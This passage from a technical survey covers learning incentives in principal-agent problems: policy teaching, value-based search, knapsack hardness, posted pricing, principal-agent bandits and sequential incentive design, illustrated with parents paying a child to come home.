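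The centroid rule can still work despite such errors. Haghtalab and colleagues show this in four applications, including a security game in which a defender spreads limited protection over n targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each target. It tries the centroid of the remaining protection plans, sees which target the attacker chooses, and infers that this target needs at least the protection it had, minus an allowance for ε. By an approximate version of Grünbaum's theorem, each trial shrinks the set of remaining plans by a constant fraction, unless the defender can drop a target from the search altogether. The number of trials grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with the order of n³ for the best earlier method. The total loss over T rounds is on the order of n(log T + T_β), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, so the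 agent's patience adds a fixed amount to the loss instead of multiplying it.

The principal has to know β, or an upper bound on it, to set the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues also handle an unknown β in security games and pricing. The principal runs several copies of its method, each with a longer delay than the last, and keeps only the possibilities that the copies agree on. This increases the loss by a factor of about log T in security games.

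### Hidden actions as well as hidden rewards

Policy teaching assumes that the principal sees the agent's actions. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. The principal knows neither its own reward function nor the agent's, and in each round it observes only the outcome and its own reward. The agent has a private type, which affects its preferences and changes at random from round to round. The agent knows everything about the problem, including the principal's learning rule, and discounts future rewards by a factor below 1 that the principal does not know.

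In each round, the principal announces how it will act for each type the agent might report. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, the principal acts as announced, and the agent then takes an action that the principal does not see. The principal again asks the agent directly about its type, which Zhang and Parkes wanted to avoid, but the agent only has to choose from a short list of types.

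Wu and colleagues again use delay to make the agent behave almost myopically, then estimate the rewards of all the types together. A procedure like the parents' halving of the interval narrows down the directions in which the types' rewards point, and a matching step works out which measurements belong to the same type. The number of rounds needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the precision. The principal learns each type's rewards up to a constant and a positive factor, which is enough to predict which menu entry each type will choose. While the principal is still uncertain, it considers only menus that should keep the agent honest under every estimate it has not ruled out, and picks the one that looks best for itself.

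Over T rounds, the principal's total loss compared with the best fixed menu for a myopic agent grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. The guarantee requires that the agent types have distinct preferences, each type appears with some minimum frequency, and the agent discounts the future while the principal does not.

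## Seeking the most valuable policy or the cheapest offers

So far the parents have had one target, and any offer within their budget that achieved it was good enough. But they may value some outcomes more than others. They might prefer that the child come straight home, but would rather the child stop at the park first than stay out. They may also care how much of the budget they spend. In either case, they have to keep searching after they find an offer that works.

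### Keeping the best result so far

In the 2008 value-based problem, the principal has its own reward function, G(s), which gives the value to the principal of the agent being in state s. The value of a policy to the principal, V_G, is computed from G in the same way that the agent's value is computed from R. The principal looks for an admissible offer that induces the policy with the highest V_G from the start state.

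Zhang and Parkes adapt the loop by recording V_max, the value of the best policy the agent has followed so far, starting with its unpaid behaviour. In each round, the principal considers only guesses under which some admissible offer would induce a policy worth at least V_max + κ, where κ is the smallest improvement it cares about. It makes that offer, adds the constraints from the response, and raises V_max if the response is worth more than any before it, even if the principal expected a different one. When no such guess is left, the principal goes back to its best offer.

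In the example of the child who can get home by the road or through the park, the child's rewards are 0.8 for the park, 0.5 for home and −0.6 for the road. To the parents, each step at home is worth 3, each step in the park −1 and the road 0. Counted from the first step after school, taking the road home is worth 3 to them, stopping at the park and then coming home is worth 2, and staying in the park is worth −2. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the strictness margin is tiny. The budget is now 0.8, so the offer for the road plus the offer per step at home can be at most 1.6.

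| Round | Offer for the road | Offer per step at home | Child's response | Value to the parents | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | through the park, then home | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | through the park, then home | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 0.15 | stays in the park | −2 | 2 |

After the first round, only the road could be an improvement, so the parents look for preferences that would lead the child to take it. The first two responses show that the child prefers the park to the road by at least 1.2. The third shows that the child would lose at least 1.6 in total by taking the road home instead of staying in the park. No offer within the budget exceeds that, so the parents stop and go back to the first offer. If the road had been their fixed target, they would have reported FAILURE after the same three responses, although they had twice seen the child come home.

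The choice of κ affects how long the parents search. With κ = 1.5, they would have stopped after the first round, because no policy is worth 3.5 to them.

Zhang and Parkes prove that the search ends with a policy worth at most κ less than the best one that an admissible offer can induce with margin ε. In every round, either the agent refutes the guess, which rules out a small cube of reward functions, or V_max rises by at least κ. Each can happen only finitely many times. However, the algorithm as printed checks the budget only for the policy the principal expects, so if the agent responds with another policy that the principal values more, the principal records the offer without checking what that policy costs.

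The algorithm also ignores savings, because the principal replaces its best offer only when the value rises. The second offer therefore did not replace the first, although it brought the same behaviour for 0.2 in discounted spending instead of 0.4. An offer of just over 0.3 for each step at home and nothing for the road would have cost about 0.15.

### Why the inner problem is hard

Even a principal that knows the agent's rewards exactly faces a hard problem when it must also choose the target policy. Suppose the parents want the child to run errands on the way home and can spend 1 in total. The child would do the shopping for 0.6, return the library books for 0.5 and post a letter for 0.5. These errands are worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the parents, respectively. The shopping has the highest value for its price, but if they pay for it, they can't afford another errand and get only 5. Paying for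 the other two errands gives them 7.5.

The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of items, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Zhang and Parkes prove that value-based policy teaching is also NP-hard by turning any knapsack problem into a decision process. The agent passes the items one by one and takes or leaves each. Taking an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the principal the item's value. They scale up the rewards of later items so that discounting cancels out. With n items, the process needs only 2n + 2 states, so a fast method for policy teaching would also solve knapsack problems quickly.

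With a fixed target, the principal avoids this difficulty because it knows which policy to write the constraints for. Without one, both the agent's value and the principal's spending depend on a policy that is itself unknown, and the equations contain products of unknowns. Zhang and Parkes replace each product with a yes-or-no variable X(s, a), which is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and two inequalities:

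V_G(s) ≥ Q_G(s, a) − M(1 − X(s, a)) and V_G(s) ≤ Q_G(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a)).

Q_G(s, a) is the value to the principal if the agent takes a in s and then follows its policy, and M is a number larger than any possible difference between values. The inequalities force V_G(s) to equal Q_G(s, a) when X(s, a) is 1 and impose no constraint when it is 0. Similar inequalities constrain the agent's own value and the spending. The result is a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. With 16 states and 5 actions, it has 80 yes-or-no variables.

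On a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV processor, solving the program took about 20 seconds for 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes for 20 states, so the time roughly doubled with each extra state. At that rate, the same machine would take between a day and a half and ten days to solve a problem with 30 states. The two-sided slack rule requires solving three such programs in every round. This computation limits the method to small problems, even though the simulated walks home took few rounds. Knowing Rmax more precisely would help, because M could then be smaller and the solver could discard bad combinations sooner.

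The basic problem limits the principal's payments but does not subtract them from its value. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem stays NP-hard if the principal maximises its value minus what it pays, provided there is still a budget. They leave open how hard it is without a budget.

### Searching over the principal's value

In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues use a binary search instead. The principal knows a lowest and a highest possible value, G_l and G_u, and runs the loop to find a change to the environment that achieves at least their midpoint. If the loop succeeds, the principal next looks for a change that is at least κ better. If it ends in FAILURE, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit. Each attempt roughly halves the remaining range.

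The principal keeps the agent's earlier responses throughout, so the work of refuting wrong guesses does not start again with each new threshold. If the agent has a finite number of possible types, the search takes at most

⌈log₂⌈(G_u − G_l)/κ⌉⌉ rounds plus one round per type,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A website operator with 50 types of visitor, values between 0 and 100 and a κ of 1 needs at most 7 + 50 = 57 rounds.

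With the centroid theorem, the limit on rounds is the limit for one threshold multiplied by the number of thresholds tried, instead of a sum. If the search tries four thresholds in the 16-state example, the limit is 4 × 216 = 864 rounds. This is because the volume of the set of guesses can grow when the principal lowers its threshold after a FAILURE, as reward functions that were beyond its reach at the higher threshold become possible guesses again. The theorem is also of little use for choosing between the road and the park, because the set of guesses is usually not convex when the principal would accept several policies.

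It does suit a principal who has one target and wants to pay less. Suppose that the child in the one-choice example has x = 1.3, and that a return home is worth 3 to the parents in every round. An accepted offer of d is then worth 3 − d to them. If they search in steps of 0.25, they first aim for a value of 1.5 by offering 1.5, which the child accepts. They then aim for 2.25, 2 and 1.75 by offering 0.75, 1 and 1.25, all of which the child refuses. They go back to offering 1.5, which is 0.2 more than the child needs and therefore within their tolerance.

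(The printed search stops when the lower and upper limits meet. With arbitrary midpoints, repeated failures bring them ever closer without meeting, so a practical version has to move in steps.)

The parents gained nothing from looking for a cheaper offer. The child stayed in the park three times when an offer of 1.5 would have brought a net benefit of 1.5, so they lost 4.5 by searching. A finer search could have saved them up to 0.2 a round, so they would have needed at least 23 rounds to recover that loss.

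### Overpaying and losing rounds

When the child refuses an offer and stays in the park, the parents pay nothing, but they lose the whole net benefit of a return, here 3 − 1.3 = 1.7, however close the offer was to x. When the child accepts an offer of d, they lose d − x compared with parents who know x and offer barely more. The total loss over T rounds is their regret. Because a refusal adds 1.7 to regret and an offer slightly above x adds almost nothing, a principal that has to explore should mostly approach x from above.

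A seller who posts prices to a buyer with one fixed, unknown valuation faces the same problem. Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton analysed that case in 2003 for a buyer who answers honestly. In their method, the seller raises the price in small steps until the buyer refuses, then continues from the last accepted price in much smaller steps. Each new step size is the square of the current interval's width, with both measured as fractions of the original range. For the parents, who know that x is between 0 and 2, the step sizes are 1, 0.5, 0.125, 1/128 and 1/32,768.

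The parents offer 1, which the child refuses, and then 1.5, which the child accepts. They lower the offer in steps of 0.125 to 1.375, which the child accepts, and 1.25, which the child refuses, so they know that x is between 1.25 and 1.375. From 1.375 they lower the offer in steps of 1/128. The child accepts nine offers, the last of them about 1.305, and refuses the tenth. The last set of steps brings the offer to within 0.0001 of 1.3, with one more refusal.

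| Parents' rule, over 1,000 rounds | Refusals | Final offer | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| offer the whole budget every time | 0 | 2 | 700 |
| halve the interval, keep the first offer that works | 1 | 1.5 | 201.5 |
| keep halving until the interval is narrower than 0.002 | 5 | 1.301 | 9.6 |
| come down in shrinking steps | 4 | 1.300 | 7.8 |

Most of the saving comes from continuing to search at all, but the advantage of shrinking steps over halving grows with the number of rounds. Each set of steps includes at most one refusal. It also adds limited overpayment, because the parents make at most (width ÷ step) offers, each too high by at most the width, and the steps are chosen to keep the product constant. Since the step is squared every time, a million rounds need only one more set of steps than a thousand. Total regret therefore grows as log log T, whereas the number of refusals under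 halving grows as log T.

All this assumes that the child accepts any offer above x. A patient child who sees the offers fall after every acceptance would start refusing them.

### Several options and an unknown benefit

The parents may also not know what each outcome is worth to them. Perhaps the library is nearly as good as home and the child dislikes it less, but they can learn its value only by having the child go there. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal in this position. The agent has K actions with fixed rewards s_a between 0 and 1, which only the agent knows. In each round, the principal attaches a payment to one action, and the agent takes whichever action is then best for it. The principal sees the choice and receives a random reward whose mean θ_a it does not know.

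To make the agent take action a, the principal must pay slightly more than max s − s_a, the difference between the agent's reward for its favourite action and its reward for a. If the principal knew both its own rewards and the agent's, it would pick the action with the highest θ_a − (max s − s_a), where θ_a is the principal's reward for a. Since max s is the same for every action, this is the action with the highest sum of the principal's and the agent's rewards. Suppose a return home is worth 3 to the parents and a visit to the library 2.5, while the child's rewards are 0.8 for the park, −0.5 for home and 0.2 for the library. Home leaves the parents 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 and the library leaves them 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, so they should pay the child to go to the library.

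Scheid and colleagues define regret as the principal's loss in net reward (its reward minus the payment) compared with offering the best fixed payment on the best action. Their method first estimates the payment needed for each action by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Over T total rounds, this takes about log₂ T rounds per action to narrow the interval to 1/T, and the method then adds another 1/T to the payment to avoid ties. With three actions and 1,000 total rounds, the search takes 30 rounds. After that, the principal can get the agent to take any action by offering the payment found for it. The principal can then choose among the actions based on net reward, using any standard bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards.

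With a common bandit algorithm, the regret grows at most as √(KT log T), apart from smaller terms. The main term of the bound is about 0.54 a round for five actions and 10,000 rounds, and 0.07 for a million rounds. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the regret grows only as log T. Halving adds little to the regret, and a cleverer search for the payments would hardly lower it, because learning the principal's own benefits takes far longer. Scheid and colleagues also treat sets of actions that change from round to round, where both parties' rewards depend linearly on d features of an action. Their bound for this case is of the order of d√T log T, and no method can do better than the order of d√T, even on an easier problem.

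The principal learns how far each action's reward lies below that of the agent's favourite action. As before, it cannot learn a constant added to all the rewards. The loop for a single target never determines most of these gaps, but a principal that chooses between targets has to know how large an incentive each one requires.

The earlier *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) is closer to Zhang and Parkes's method. The principal offers a payment for every action at once and keeps every reward vector s that fits the agent's choices. If the agent chose action i under payments π, then s_i + π_i must be at least s_a + π_a for every other action a. Dogan and colleagues also remove the undetermined constant by setting the first action's reward to 0.

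They assume that the agent knows its own average rewards, that these never change, and that the principal can pay enough to make the agent prefer any action. *When the Agent Learns Too* keeps the assumption about payments but does not assume that the agent knows its average rewards. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024) also deals with agents that are still learning.

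Dogan and colleagues' principal makes a completely random offer in round t with probability m/t, where m is at least 4. Otherwise, it picks an estimate of the agent's rewards that fits all the responses so far and pays for the action with the highest estimated net reward, adding a safety amount in case the estimate is wrong. Dogan and colleagues state that regret over T rounds, compared with a principal that knows both parties' average rewards, grows at most as √(T log T).

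One reason to be cautious about this bound is that its constant can grow exponentially with the number of actions, as Scheid and colleagues point out. If the agent's rewards span a range of 2 and payments may exceed the highest reward by 1, this growth alone makes the main term 81 times as large for ten actions as for two.

The bound also seems to require more random offers than the method makes. The safety amount is 2√(ln(N − 1)/(α(N − 1))), where N is the number of random offers so far and α is a constant below 1. Dogan and colleagues apply their method to payments that encourage patients to take statins, with one offer a week for 2,100 weeks, or about 40 years. With m = 4, the principal makes only about 25 random offers in that time, so the safety amount is still at least 0.7 a week at the end. The stated rate would follow if N grew in proportion to the number of rounds, but N grows only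 with the logarithm of that number. Making more random offers would shrink the safety amount, but each one also has a cost.

The method also assumes that the agent does not bluff. In one example, an agent raises its total per round from 4 to 9.5 by always acting as if it had different rewards.

Neither method includes states. A principal could in theory treat each policy of a decision process as one action, but with 16 states and 5 actions it would have to search for the prices of about 150 billion policies.

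### The cheapest offers for an agent that moves between states

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) returns to a problem with states and looks for the cheapest offers. The principal wants the agent to reach a set of target states with the highest possible probability. It has no budget limit and can pay for actions as well as states. The agent has one of a finite number of known reward functions, called types, but the principal does not know which. The principal minimises the expected total payment to the most expensive type.

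Their agent is more short-sighted than the child, because it chooses whichever action gives it the most in the current step without planning ahead. Savas and colleagues show that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead is no easier to influence, and that the principal can handle such an agent by adding a step counter to the states.

The principal can easily find a set of offers that works by calculating what each type would need to take the desired action in each state, then offering the largest of these amounts. This may cost far more than necessary, since the principal pays as if every type were the most demanding one at every step.

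Finding the cheapest offers is much harder. If the principal may base each offer on the full history so far, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. If the principal must fix its offers for each state in advance, the decision version is NP-complete, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. It remains NP-complete if the principal may pay for only one action in each state, even when the agent's rewards do not depend on the state. In the proofs, the principal may have to learn the agent's type along the way in order to reach the target cheaply.

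This difficulty does not arise if one type is dominant, meaning that it demands at least as much as any other type for every action in every state. The principal can then plan for that type alone, and Savas and colleagues find the cheapest offers by solving two linear programs. A dominant type always exists when the child makes a single choice. If x could be 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the child with x = 1.5 is dominant, and the parents offer just over 1.5. Learning the true x would not lower their worst-case cost, but it would lower their regret, because parents who keep paying that much to a child with x = 0.5 overpay by 1 in every round.

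When no type is dominant, an offer can be worth making because the agent's response reveals its type. In one example, a shop wants to sell four products, one at a time, to a customer of one of three types. All three types need discounts to buy, and each associates product 1 with a different one of the other products. Savas and colleagues formulate the problem as a mixed integer program, which took 0.4 seconds to solve. In the solution, the shop first discounts only product 1, by just enough for every type to buy it. It then discounts the other three products equally, and each type buys the one it associates with product 1. The shop sets all its discounts in advance, but makes them depend on what the customer has bought so far, so later discounts are adapted to the customer's type.

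Finding an exact solution can be impractical for larger problems. In one example, a ridesharing company wants to pay a driver in Austin, Texas, to move to a particular part of the city. The city is divided into 54 regions, and the driver may be one of three types, who care about distance, congestion or both. The exact program had 937 yes-or-no variables, and the solver ran out of memory after six hours. Savas and colleagues then used an approximate method, which starts from a trial solution and repeatedly solves an easier problem that resembles the original near the latest solution. It took about 26 minutes, and the resulting offers cost at most 1.52 times the minimum.
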